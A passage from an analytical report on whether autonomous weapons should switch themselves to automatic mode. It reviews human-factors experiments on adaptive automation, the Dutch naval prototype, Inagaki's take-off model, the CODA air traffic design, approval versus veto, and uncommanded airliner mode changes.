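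Wood distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what their users have decided, from "will-offloading" ones, which replace the user's decision. A doctrine statement for low, fast missiles seems to extend the captain's will, and a self-switching rule that the captain had deliberately set for the same missiles might too. A workload trigger is much harder to defend this way, because it gives the weapon decisions about targets that the captain had chosen to leave to the crew. The owner in the thermostat example also knew that the thermostat was on, and Wood's argument assumes that the weapon's users are trying to obey the law.

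Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) note in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that an autonomous weapon is triggered by its surroundings, so its user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A weapon that switches itself to automatic adds to that uncertainty, because its user also does not know when it will be in automatic mode. To compensate for the user's uncertainty, Boulanin and colleagues propose limiting the types of target, the area and the duration, keeping civilians out of the area, and letting someone supervise and intervene.

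They and Wood disagree less than their starting points suggest, because both rely heavily on limits people set in advance. Those limits might restrict a self-switching weapon to missiles within ten kilometres, return it to its previous mode after two minutes, and prevent it from switching near civilian air routes. A captain who approved these limits would have made a real decision about what the weapon could do, but not about when it would switch.

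### A minimum time to decide

In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission made it necessary, but would have to notify Congress. The proposal excludes defensive systems that must respond without delay. Existing US policy makes a similar exception for some defences against saturation attacks.

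ARI chose five seconds because, on its reading of the research, people cannot form even a minimal picture of a situation in less than about three seconds, and gain little more after about seven. One study it cites is a laboratory experiment on how quickly drivers take in traffic, which is quite different from judging whether a radar track is an airliner. ARI also says that when an engagement takes ten seconds or less, the difference between manual and automatic modes is meaningless, because the operator cannot take in and override a recommendation in that time. If so, a five-second window is too short. ARI concedes that the window would not guarantee meaningful oversight, and calls it a precondition for other measures such as training and better displays.

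An operator who considers eight missiles in turn, with five seconds for each, needs 40 seconds. That fits within the 99 seconds available against the slower missiles, but not within the 32 seconds available against the faster ones. If all eight five-second windows ran at once, the delay would be five seconds, but the operator would have less than a second for each missile.

The proposal excludes urgent defences, so it would probably not apply to most of the weapons for which anyone would want self-switching. Congress or a navy could instead apply the window to the change of mode. The weapon would warn the crew five seconds before switching itself to automatic, and any member of the watch with the authority could stop it. This would add a single five-second delay for the whole raid, during which the slower missile would travel about 1.5 kilometres and the faster one 4.5. The warning would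 give an alert crew that knew the tracks were friendly a chance to prevent the switch, but it would not help a crew too busy to read it.

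## Experiments on who should turn automation on

The proposal for self-switching weapons relies on Rouse's claim that busy people cannot spare the attention to ask for help. Psychologists have tested versions of this claim since at least 1991. They usually give people several tasks at once, let a computer take over one of them from time to time, and vary whether the person or the computer starts the takeover.

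The early results that Inagaki collects are mixed. Hancock, Arthur and Caird found in 1991 that people who decided for themselves when to automate one task managed a second task more efficiently. Harris and colleagues later found that leaving the choice to people could work less well when the workload changed abruptly, and that tired people were less likely to turn automation on even when they were supposed to. A surprise attack late in a long watch would combine an abrupt change in workload with a tired operator.

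### Brain signals or a space bar

The most informative comparison is *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006). Their longer NASA report, *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, covers the same work. They ran two experiments with 40 students each, and dropped four from each who could not do the tasks. The students had to keep a moving circle on cross hairs with a joystick, hold two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons by switching pumps, and watch four gauges for faults. The computer could take over only the joystick task.

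In the first experiment, all the students wore electrodes on the scalp, and the computer calculated an index of how engaged each of them was:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Alpha, beta and theta are the shares of the brain signal's power in three frequency bands. Beta is the fastest, and more of it indicates greater engagement. The computer updated the index every two seconds and compared it with the student's average from a practice session. For half the students, it switched the joystick task between manual and automatic to pull engagement back toward that average.

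In the second experiment, half the students pressed the space bar whenever they felt their performance slipping. Each press automated the joystick task for ten seconds, the average length of an automated period in the first experiment.

The other half of the students in each experiment were "yoked" to a partner. If the partner's joystick task became automatic at 2:10 and again at 4:35, theirs did too, and they had no say in it. Because both got the same help at the same moments, a difference in their fuel management comes from one of them having chosen it. Without yoking, a student who pressed the space bar often would get more automation than one who didn't, and the difference might reflect the amount of help. Choosing gives a person the extra job of deciding, but it also means that the help arrives when that person wants it.

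| What set the switching times | Reported workload (0 to 100) | Fuel error |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own brain signals | 58.6 | 159.8 |
| Another student's brain signals | 63.3 | 146.3 |
| The student's own key presses | 73.5 | 182.8 |
| Another student's key presses | 60.5 | 127.7 |

Students who pressed the key made significantly larger fuel errors and reported significantly more workload than their yoked partners. The burden of deciding when to get help evidently outweighed the benefit of good timing, which supports Rouse.

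But the first experiment offers little support for letting the machine decide when to switch. Students whose own brain signals controlled the switching did not differ significantly from their partners on any of the three tasks or in workload. The only benefit was for students whom a questionnaire had classed as complacent about automation. They remembered instrument readings about as well as the others when their own signals set the schedule, but worse when another student's signals did.

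The three groups that had nothing to decide all reported a workload of around 60. The reduction in workload therefore seems to have come mostly from not having to choose, and hardly at all from timing the help to each student's needs. A captain who activates a rule before an attack also spares the crew that choice during it, so these results support advance authorisation about as well as they support a weapon that switches modes by itself.

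Bailey and colleagues also compared the brain-signal group directly with the key-press group. The brain-signal group's workload was 20 per cent lower, but its performance was not significantly different. According to the 2006 article, the brain-signal group was more aware of its instruments, but in the NASA report that difference was only 68 per cent against 64 per cent and was not significant, so it is weak evidence.

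Most students who had the key used it sparingly, spending only about 7 per cent of the time in automatic mode. Those who pressed it more often also tracked worse, which Bailey and colleagues attribute to the distraction of pressing it. It is at least as likely that poor tracking led to more presses, because students were told to press the key when their performance slipped.

The ten-second limit probably overstates how burdensome choosing would be for a weapon's operator. A student had to ask twelve times to get two minutes of automation, while an officer switches Phalanx to automatic only once.

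### Suggestions and mandates

Hancock (2007), in *On the Process of Automation Transition in Multitask Human–Machine Systems*, tested 32 experienced pilots on a similar set of tasks. The computer could take over tracking under four procedures, ranging from the system starting the automation itself to the pilot starting it. The two in between were "pilot command by negation", which roughly means vetoing a change of mode, and "pilot command by initiation", which roughly means approving one.

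Under the system-initiated procedure, pilots tracked differently than under all the others and felt more fatigued. Hancock concludes that performance and perceived demand were both "greater" when the machine made the choice. This suggests that pilots tracked better but found the work harder, although the wording leaves some doubt about whether they tracked better. He also found that a visual warning alone was slightly more taxing than a sound or a combination of the two, which matters for a console already crowded with tracks.

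The procedure with a veto did not show the same effect on tracking as the one in which the system acted alone. Both are system-invoked, so the power to refuse a shift may matter even when the system starts it. However, a crew under attack may not have the time to refuse that a pilot in a simulator has.

These results conflict with those of Bailey and colleagues, whose students found it more demanding to choose for themselves when to turn automation on. Experience may explain the difference, since pilots are used to commanding an autopilot and may resent or distrust one that engages itself, while the students had no such habits. If so, a trained crew would find choosing less of a burden than the students did.

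Clamann, working under the human-factors researcher David Kaber, compared a computer that suggested automation with one that imposed it. Forty novices directed simulated air traffic while watching a gauge, and the computer used their performance on the gauge to detect when they were overloaded. Each person who received automation had one trial in which the computer suggested it and one in which the computer imposed it. During the automated periods, they controlled traffic significantly better when the computer had only suggested automation.

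Clamann expected that having to answer suggestions would hurt performance when the automation helped with analysis and decisions, but found no evidence of this. The test was not very sensitive, because the 40 participants were divided among four types of automation and a control group. Still, the main result raises doubts about letting a weapon switch itself, because the same measurement detected overload in both conditions and people did better when they made the final decision.

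*The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk et al., 2023) describes a 2013 study in which Sauer and colleagues tested operators under stress. Operators performed better under normal conditions when the machine controlled the level of automation, but those who controlled it themselves reported less workload, more awareness and more trust. Operators also tended to change the level as little as possible, so they never learned much about how the other levels behaved. A crew that rarely uses automatic mode might have the same problem.

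Sauer and colleagues suggested that the machine could alert operators when more automation was available and leave the decision to them, which is close to what worked best for Clamann. This answers half of Rouse's argument, because a busy crew no longer has to notice that it needs help, though it still has to respond.

Saghafian and colleagues reviewed 14 studies, which disagree even on basic points. Sauer found lower workload when the operator was in control, but another team, which measured workload both objectively and by asking people, found the opposite. Eleven of the 14 studies concerned cars or aerospace, and only one was maritime.

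### What a simulator leaves out

A student who lets the circle drift off the cross hairs can bring it back a second later, but nobody can undo a missile strike on an airliner. These experiments are therefore evidence about attention, and much weaker evidence about how readily a person should give up a decision to kill. Still, a burden that appears in a quiet laboratory, such as the effort of deciding when to automate, is unlikely to disappear in combat.

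The participants also had no reason to hold back. A slow response in a tracking task nearly always means that the person is falling behind, but on a ship it may mean that an officer suspects the track is friendly. Professional pilots bring real habits and skills to a simulator, but they too know that nobody will die if they approve the wrong action.

The experiments also differ from service at sea in how often the choice arises. Bailey and colleagues gave each student three 15-minute trials in which automation might come on many times, whereas an Aegis ship may sail for months without needing automatic mode. They therefore measured the burden of choosing often. The crew of the Stark did not recognise that they had a choice to make, and no one can reproduce that in volunteers who have just read instructions telling them when to press the key.

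Cummings built a simulation in which people supervised Tomahawk cruise missiles while answering questions by text chat, which was used to measure their workload and awareness. Some became so absorbed in the chat that they neglected the missiles, and the mission suffered. A trigger based on how promptly people answered the chat would have wrongly indicated that they were coping well.

### The Dutch naval prototype

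The closest test of the proposal is a prototype that a Dutch team built for warship command centres. Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft (2009) describe its framework in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, and knew of no adaptive automation in operational use at the time. Later work on military crews has also relied on simulators. For example, *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes a system that behaves like an extra member of a helicopter crew and adjusts its help to the others' workload.

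The prototype's four levels of automation determine what the computer may do with its own assessment of each track. At ADVICE, the officer can look up that assessment. At CONSENT, the computer also points out where its assessment differs from the officer's. At VETO, it acts on its assessment and alerts the officer, who can intervene. At SYSTEM, it takes over the task entirely. The levels apply to particular tasks and tracks, so the computer could identify ten routine aircraft while the officer dealt with the rest.

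Officers set upper and lower limits on the automation beforehand, in what Arciszewski and colleagues call working agreements. The prototype combines both approaches, because the shifts in automation are system-invoked but must stay within those limits.

#### How slow is too slow

*A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control* (De Greef and Arciszewski, 2007) describes a system in which one trigger for giving the machine authority is how long an officer takes to acknowledge the computer's alerts. De Greef and Arciszewski calculated the threshold from one officer's responses in three scenarios. The average was 32.9 seconds and the standard error 3 seconds, so the machine would gain authority at 35.9 seconds.

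That threshold is questionable. De Greef and Arciszewski state the rule both for an average response and for any single one, but a standard error measures how precisely an average is known, and it shrinks as responses accumulate. If an officer's response times have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the standard error is 3 seconds after 100 alerts and 1.5 after 400, although the officer has become no more consistent. For single responses, the threshold would move toward the officer's own average, and ordinary delays would exceed it. In one scenario the officer exceeded it on seven of 21 alerts. De Greef and Arciszewski accept that the measure cannot work alone.

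Another difficulty is that people adjust to their workload too. Veltman and Jansen (2006), in *The role of operator state assessment in adaptive automation*, warned that the combination may become unstable if the operator and the task adapt to each other at the same time. For example, an officer who slows down might have some tracks handed to the machine, speed up, get them back and slow down again.

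#### The trial with naval officers

The team tried the prototype with four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy, all with several years' experience. After a day of training, they worked through scenarios of about 20 minutes each at a simulated command workstation. Two scenarios involved conventional air and surface warfare, and two involved smuggling with a possible terrorist attack.

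*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (2010) reports that the adaptive system raised efficiency by 60 per cent, and by 65 per cent in the more complicated asymmetric scenarios, with no negative side effects. De Greef and Arciszewski report no change in the officers' own ratings of workload and trust.

This is an impressive gain for a system that professionals had used for two days. But the trial compared adaptive automation with no adaptation, not with automation that the officers could turn on themselves. Some or all of the 60 per cent might have come from having the extra help, regardless of who or what turned it on. A group that could turn the automation on themselves, or a yoked group like Bailey's, would have separated the effect of the help from the effect of how it was triggered.

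The runs without adaptation may be the best evidence for Rouse's argument. Officers faced more ambiguous tracks in the smuggling scenarios than in the warfare scenarios, left more alerts unanswered and took longer to respond, yet they rated their workload no higher. De Greef and Arciszewski think that the officers kept their effort comfortable by attending to a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of leaving other tracks unidentified. One officer admitted that he should have given the maximum rating for much of the time, because he had not finished the work. People who do not feel overloaded are unlikely to press a button for help.

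In the same runs, warfare officers left more alerts unanswered than assistants did, mainly in the harder scenarios. De Greef and Arciszewski attribute this to training. Warfare officers learn to concentrate on possible threats and leave routine tracks to an assistant, but in these trials they worked alone. A trigger based on unanswered alerts would therefore have given the machine more authority over the warfare officers' work than over the assistants', even though the officers were more senior and were setting priorities as the navy had taught them.

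#### Whether the machine could fire

The officers' job included defending the ship, which could require destroying hostile craft. An experimenter played the sailors who operated the guns and the fire-control radar. De Greef and Arciszewski do not say whether the machine in this trial could order a shot if the crew did not engage a hostile missile. The reported gain is in overall efficiency, which does not separate decisions to fire from other tasks.

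A working agreement could leave the decision to fire with the crew by limiting engagements to CONSENT, while letting identification rise to SYSTEM. But the officer approving a shot would still rely on the machine's identification.

### Inagaki's take-off problem

Experiments of this kind compare averages over many minutes. Inagaki used mathematics to examine a decision that takes a second or two, and concluded that the computer should sometimes have the authority.

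If a warning indicates that an engine has failed while an airliner is accelerating down the runway, the pilot should abandon the take-off if the plane is below a commit speed called V1, and otherwise continue into the air and make an emergency landing. Near V1, the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the warning, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to slow down.

Inagaki assumes that the sensor can give false warnings, and that the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, since a burst tyre or a bird strike may resemble an engine failure. The harm from a wrong or late decision depends on the situation. He compares the expected losses and proves, within the model, that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should decide well below V1, and the computer should decide very near V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, who should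 decide depends on the circumstances.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a proportion p of warnings are real. The person responds too late to a real warning with probability h, at a cost L, and recognises a false warning with probability c. Acting on a false warning costs A. A machine that acts on every warning then does better than the person if

p × h × L > (1 − p) × c × A

The left side is the expected harm from the pilot's hesitation, and the right side is the expected harm the pilot prevents by catching false warnings. Suppose 95 per cent of warnings are real, and the pilot hesitates over one in ten of these and catches 80 per cent of the false ones. At low speed, a late response does little harm, perhaps 0.1, and a needless stop does 1. The left side is then about 0.01 and the right side 0.04, so the pilot should decide. Near V1, an aircraft that starts braking late may run off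 the end of the runway. If a late response there does a harm of 20 and a needless stop does 5, the left side is 1.9 and the right side 0.2, so the computer should decide.

Inagaki also considered changing the display to help the pilot. The usual display shows an engine failure, and the pilot must work out whether to stop, if the aircraft is below V1, or continue, if it is above. A display showing "Go" or "Abort" would remove that step, and his model implies that the pilot could keep authority throughout only with a change of this sort. In a later experiment with Takae and Moray, however, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass to the computer.

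For a weapon, much depends on p and c. Nine of the eleven engagements by American Patriots in 2003 were against real missiles. If the same proportion of warnings were true, and the crew hesitated and caught errors as often as the pilot in the example, the machine would do better only if letting a missile through was at least 1.8 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. If the crew caught only one false warning in ten, the machine would do better even if letting a missile through was only about a quarter as bad. Poor crew training can therefore strengthen the case for machine authority even when the weapon is no more accurate.

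Reliability is also harder to establish for weapons. Engineers can estimate how often an engine sensor gives false warnings, and nobody is trying to fool it. The rate of false missile warnings depends on how many friendly aircraft are nearby, how well their identification equipment works and what the enemy is doing, so a rate measured in peacetime may be badly wrong in a war.

In Inagaki's problem, authority shifts at a speed the crew can know before the aircraft starts to roll. An airline could write the rule down and brief its pilots on it. In that respect, the rule is more like a captain's narrow doctrine statement for close, fast missiles than like a weapon taking over because its crew seems busy.

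### Explicit limits in air traffic control

A European design for an air traffic control assistant, CODA, allows system-invoked shifts except for the most dangerous decisions. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*. In Manual mode, CODA only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light mode, it offers to take over routine tasks and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong mode, it takes them over without waiting for approval, notifies the controller and allows a short time for a veto.

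CODA rates traffic, task load and the controller's mental state from 1 (low) to 3 (high), both now and as predicted for the near future. It takes a weighted average of the two ratings for each factor, and the highest of the three averages determines the mode. For example, if traffic is rated 2 now and predicted to be 3, equal weights give 2.5. To prevent rapid switching between modes, the score must stay above a threshold for a minimum time before the mode goes up, and must fall below a lower threshold before the mode goes down.

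CODA can enter and remain in Proactive-Strong only while it has a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. A weapon that switched itself to automatic because its crew had stopped responding would do the reverse, gaining authority when it had the least information about its operators. This difference is defensible only if the crew may be dead and a missile is on its way.

In every mode, the controller handles all tasks involved in keeping aircraft apart. Whether CODA may help with an instruction depends on the instruction's purpose. It may help with a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, for example, but not with the same change to prevent a collision. It also does not act on any flight in a suspected conflict. A comparable system on a warship would take over routine tracks when the crew was busy but would never gain the authority to fire.

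Veyrié and colleagues developed these rules in three workshops with eight expert controllers, and did not measure whether CODA improves performance. Their most useful finding for weapons is that controllers reviewing the final prototype called its five-second veto period "much too short", preferring ten seconds or, better still, 15. ARI proposes the same five seconds for lethal decisions. Only two expert controllers attended the review session, but they wanted more time even for routine jobs such as changing an aircraft's transponder code.

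Fifteen seconds is nearly half the warning a ship has of a missile flying at 900 metres a second, which would cover 13.5 kilometres in that time. The controllers also wanted five or six minutes' notice of mode changes, because a change affects how they plan. A ship could give its crew that much notice only if it had detected the raid well beyond the horizon, and then an officer would have time to turn on automatic mode by hand.

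## Experiments on approving an action against vetoing it

If CODA had waited for approval, the air traffic controllers who found its five-second veto too short would have faced no deadline, but nothing would have happened until they answered. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied both arrangements with pilots, air traffic controllers and people supervising simulated uncrewed aircraft. They found that people asked to approve actions often approved ones they should have refused, and that people with a veto may not use it in time.

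### Where the two terms come from

Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, applied both terms to cockpits around 1991. Under management by consent, the automation works alone toward goals the pilots set, but it needs their consent before each new phase of flight or critical procedure. The first example Billings knew of was the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enabled it. Under management by exception, the automation flies the whole mission unless the pilot objects.

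Billings favoured exploring management by consent because it keeps pilots involved, shows them what the aircraft is about to do and lets them stop it. Management by exception saves work, but pilots with little to do for hours get tired, lose concentration and lose track of the flight. He added that consent had to be informed, and that researchers still had to find out how to keep it from becoming "perfunctory".

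*To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces management by exception to factory management. In 1911, Frederick Taylor advised that an assistant should go through all the reports first and point out only unusually good or bad results to the manager. Engineers took up the idea in the 1970s and replaced the assistant with a computer. An officer with a veto over a missile launch has only seconds to act, while Taylor's manager could usually wait until the next morning to deal with a bad result.

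### What pilots prefer

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots for *Automation Management Strategies*. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, mostly because they wanted to stay in control. They moved toward management by exception when time was short, when they were busy or when the task was not critical.

A crew defending a ship against missiles is rushed and busy, which favours a veto, but the task is as critical as any, which favours approval. The survey does not show which consideration would matter more.

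Of the pilots, 78.2 per cent said that automation had surprised them at some point, and many thought overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both. In a weapon, a veto that takes several steps may come too late, and one that an officer can trigger by accident may leave a missile unengaged.

### Approving something other than what was intended

Pilots don't always use consent well, even though they may prefer it. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) reports an experiment in which 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents under instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or correct what the automation proposed. Pilots often missed the conflict, especially when short of time, and let the action go ahead.

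In some of the conflicts, the instruction itself contained incompatible goals. In others, the instruction was acceptable but the automation carried it out incorrectly. Pilots were particularly bad at detecting these implementation errors, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example of automation doing too much. When a pilot tells the flight computer to use a different runway, the computer also deletes the height limits already stored for the descent, since a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. The pilot who approves the runway change therefore also approves the deletion without knowing it. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet the deleted limits.

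Olson explains that pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments. They look for the effects they expect, so they easily miss unexpected ones. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed to catch an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

Trust also affected how well pilots detected conflicts. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots did worse if they had high trust in air traffic control, and also if they had low trust in the automation. The distrustful pilots may have checked more carefully but watched for the wrong kind of failure. Whatever the reason, telling a weapon's crew to be suspicious of the computer may not be enough to make the crew's approval more informed.

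### Approval as a reflex

In those descents, pilots approved actions they had not fully understood. People can also stop checking because the computer is nearly always right. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues that closely resembles approving targets. Participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and choose a friendly unit to attack it. One version of the computer aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. Three other versions recommended pairings, as a ranked list, the best three options or a single best choice. The recommendations were correct 80 per cent of the time in some trials and 60 per cent in others.

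Correct recommendations made people more accurate and much quicker. When the recommendations were wrong, accuracy fell sharply in all three versions, but it did not fall when the computer had supplied only facts. Wrong recommendations also did more harm when the computer was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent, evidently because participants had learned that checking was seldom worthwhile.

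If operators trust a computer more as it improves, they may miss a larger share of its errors, which offsets part of the improvement. Suppose a computer makes 40 wrong recommendations in a hundred and its operator misses half of them, so 20 get through. Engineers then halve its errors to 20 in a hundred, but the operator now trusts it more and misses 80 per cent of them, so 16 still get through, only a fifth fewer than before.

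A navy would not accept a weapon that was wrong one time in five. If the pattern holds at higher reliability, which Rovira's experiment did not test, a person approving a highly reliable weapon's shots would catch almost none of its rare errors. Speed makes this worse because an operator who approves a correct request every few seconds gets into a rhythm, and the one wrong request looks much like the others. Patriot crews in 2003 had reason to approve requests this way, since their training rewarded speed and trust in the software.

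Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that computers can safely do most of the gathering and analysing of information, but that people should be more involved in high-risk decisions. They cite the American THAAD missile-defence system, which automates much of the engagement but leaves people to carry it out. Giving a crew facts instead of recommendations would prevent it from approving recommendations by reflex, but an officer facing eight missiles would not have time to compare the facts on each.

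### Approval and veto with uncrewed aircraft

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) made the most direct comparison. Their participants supervised up to four simulated uncrewed aircraft under manual control, management by consent (approval) or management by exception (veto), with a decision aid that varied in accuracy. Management by consent gave the best performance and situational awareness. But Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a later study by Ruff's group found no difference, so the advantage of approval over a veto is not well established.

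Cummings and Mitchell also point out that Ruff's group set one level of automation for every task, from flying the aircraft to managing its mission. Approval may have helped with some tasks and not others. If it is better than a veto for choosing a route, for example, it may not be better for firing a weapon.

Their own experiment kept the flying and navigation the same and varied only the help with the mission. Twelve people, some of them military personnel, supervised four armed aircraft sent to destroy air defences. In three versions, the operators armed and fired the weapons themselves, with different displays to help them plan. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired them when an aircraft was at its assigned target within its time window, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

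Operators with the veto showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer does without checking it. This is modest evidence, since the experiment had only 12 participants. The experiment also compared the veto with firing by hand, and no version had the computer propose a shot and wait for approval. Still, operators had 30 seconds to veto, three times the minimum that CODA's controllers would have accepted, so a generous time limit does not guarantee that people will use it to check.

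Supervising by veto is also harder for operators than the small number of button presses suggests. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* estimates how many aircraft one person can manage, allowing for the time that each aircraft waits for attention. Even under management by exception, where aircraft rarely need an answer and so should wait much less, operators lose track of what is happening. The delays from this alone cut the estimated capacity by 36 per cent, so someone who seemed able to manage ten aircraft could manage only about six.

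### How a veto lapses

Suppose a weapon alerts its operator before each shot and fires after ten seconds unless the operator stops it. Two alerts appear together, and the operator needs seven seconds to assess each. The table compares this with a weapon that waits for approval.

| Seconds after the alerts | If each shot needs approval | If each shot goes ahead without a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both shots wait, and the operator starts on the first track | Both ten-second clocks start, and the operator starts on the first track |
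| 7 | The operator decides on the first and turns to the second | The operator decides on the first and turns to the second |
| 10 | The second shot still waits | The weapon fires at the second track |
| 14 | The operator decides on the second | The operator would have decided on the second |

The operator has spent three seconds on the second track when the weapon fires at it. If the operator had been busy with something else for the first four seconds, both vetoes would have lapsed. Each alert allows enough time by itself, so testing one alert at a time would not reveal the problem.

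An operator who takes seven seconds to assess an alert can assess only one in a ten-second veto window. The window would have to be 14 seconds for two simultaneous alerts and 28 for four, which is most of the warning a ship has of a low-flying missile travelling at 900 metres a second. Requiring approval also delays the fourth shot until the 28th second, and if the operator never answers, the system does not fire it.

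The operator could also veto both shots immediately, assess the tracks and then order fire on any hostile ones. This turns management by exception back into management by consent, with the veto as an extra step. It works only if the operator recognises at once that there is too little time to assess both tracks, and if a veto can be reversed quickly. Olson cites a study in which more than three-quarters of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. Stopping a weapon may likewise be easier than getting it to do something else.

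More time would not solve everything. Dekker and Woods asked four experienced air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to handle an imagined incident in a future air traffic system. In that system, aircraft chose their own routes and controllers stepped in only for exceptions. One aircraft had lost its radio and stopped reporting its height, with other traffic approaching. The group had no strict time limit for discussing the problem.

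One controller proposed taking command of all the approaching aircraft, but others objected that this would be unmanageable. Taking command of only the nearest few might have put those aircraft in conflict with the rest. The group agreed on nothing, and one controller asked whether they had to do anything at all. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Early on, a controller has too little evidence to justify intervening, and by the time they have enough, it may be too late to help.

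An officer with a veto over a weapon faces the same difficulty. When the alert appears, the officer may have no good reason to stop a shot at an unidentified track. Evidence that the track is friendly, such as a turn toward the carrier's landing pattern, may arrive after the interceptor has launched. Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine continuously show how much difficulty it is having, instead of raising an alarm at a fixed threshold. For a weapon, this could mean showing how weak each track's identification is from the moment the track appears, so that the officer knows where to look before the veto period begins.

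### Approving or vetoing a change of mode

The same choice arises when a trigger condition is met and the weapon could switch to automatic. It can either wait for the crew to approve the switch, or announce the switch and go ahead unless the crew vetoes it in time.

If the weapon requests approval, a person looking at the current traffic on the display decides whether it may fire. The request adds a task at a bad moment, but one answer covers the whole raid. If nobody answers, the weapon stays in its current mode, which the crew already knows about. Clamann found that people did better when the computer suggested automation than when it imposed it, which also favours requesting approval.

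Requiring approval fails if the crew is dead or too absorbed to read the request. It can also fail if the crew approves out of habit. Real raids are rare, so most crews will have seen the request mainly in drills, where the correct answer is nearly always yes. They may then approve it even when the display shows a friendly fighter. Drills could counter this by including false alarms, such as returning aircraft that set off the trigger.

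The crew may also approve more than it realises, as Olson and Sarter's pilots did. A message that reads "Switch to automatic?" does not show which rules will take effect or which tracks already meet them. A better message would list the tracks that the weapon would fire at immediately. An officer who saw a track believed to be an airliner on that list would have a specific reason to refuse.

With a veto, by contrast, a crew that agrees with the switch does not have to act, and the ship is still protected if its crew cannot answer. Hancock's pilots also tolerated a change better when they could veto it than when they could not. But under a veto, silence counts as permission for lethal force. The weapon switches whether the crew is silent because it agrees, because it has not seen the message or because it is still deciding.

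Which arrangement does less harm depends partly on when messages go unanswered. Let r be the proportion of triggers that are right, L the harm of failing to switch in a real raid, and A the harm of switching by mistake. A message goes unanswered with probability q₁ in a real raid and q₂ in a false one. If the crew decides correctly whenever it does answer, asking for approval does less harm than offering a veto when

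r × q₁ × L < (1 − r) × q₂ × A

Suppose one trigger in five is right, and the crew misses half the messages in real raids but only a tenth of those in false alarms. Let L be the harm from failing to switch and A the harm from switching by mistake. The expected harm from missed messages is then 0.1 × L per trigger if the crew must approve the switch, and 0.08 × A if the crew can veto it. The veto is better if L is more than 0.8 times A. This is a good argument for a veto on a trigger that detects incoming missiles, because many of its false alarms would come on quiet days, when somebody is free to stop the switch.

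A workload trigger loses that advantage because it goes off when the crew is busy, whether or not the attack is real. If the crew misses half the messages in both cases, the right side rises to 0.4 × A, and the veto is better only if failing to switch does more than four times as much harm. The crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg were busy when they fired, so the time for a veto might well have run out on either ship.

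## Airliners that changed control mode without the pilots' command

A crew can refuse a change of mode only if someone notices it. Airliners provide decades of evidence on how often people notice such changes, because their flight computers routinely change mode by themselves. For example, when an aircraft on autopilot reaches the altitude its pilots selected, the computer switches from climbing to holding that altitude. It does this without waiting for the pilots to confirm, and shows the change by replacing one short label on a display with another.

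Pilots set up most of these mode changes in advance and expect them, much as a ship's captain waits for a target to meet the criteria in a doctrine statement. The dangerous changes follow from a condition that the pilots did not know about, or did not know had been met.

### How often pilots notice

For *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Sarter and Woods asked 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe times when the flight computer had surprised them. The 135 who replied gave 28 reports of mode changes that nobody had commanded. Most often, a pilot had chosen a rate of climb or descent that the aircraft could not hold at a safe speed. The computer then dropped the chosen rate and switched to a mode that protected the speed, so the climb or descent could change sharply.

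Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, so the survey doesn't show how common such surprises were. But Sarter and Woods saw the same difficulty when they watched ten crews learning to fly the same type of aircraft. By the later sessions, the crews had mastered the routine procedures but still had trouble keeping track of mode changes they had not commanded.

Sarter and Woods then put 20 pilots through an hour-long simulated flight, 14 of them with airline experience on the 737-300. Before take-off, they asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle controls engine power, and below 64 knots it will push the throttle levers forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots described pulling the levers back but didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle, and one of the four who did mention it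 didn't know why it was necessary. Some said later that they could have held the levers back by hand, but only a pilot who expected the levers to move would have known to do so.

The pilots also had trouble taking control back near the end of the flight. When asked how they would leave the automatic approach mode if a controller suddenly told them to turn, seven could not name any method.

These answers show what pilots know about the modes, but not whether they see the modes change. To find out, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. *Analysis of Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, by Mumaw, Billman and Feary, gives the share of mode changes that the pilots did not look at within 20 seconds.

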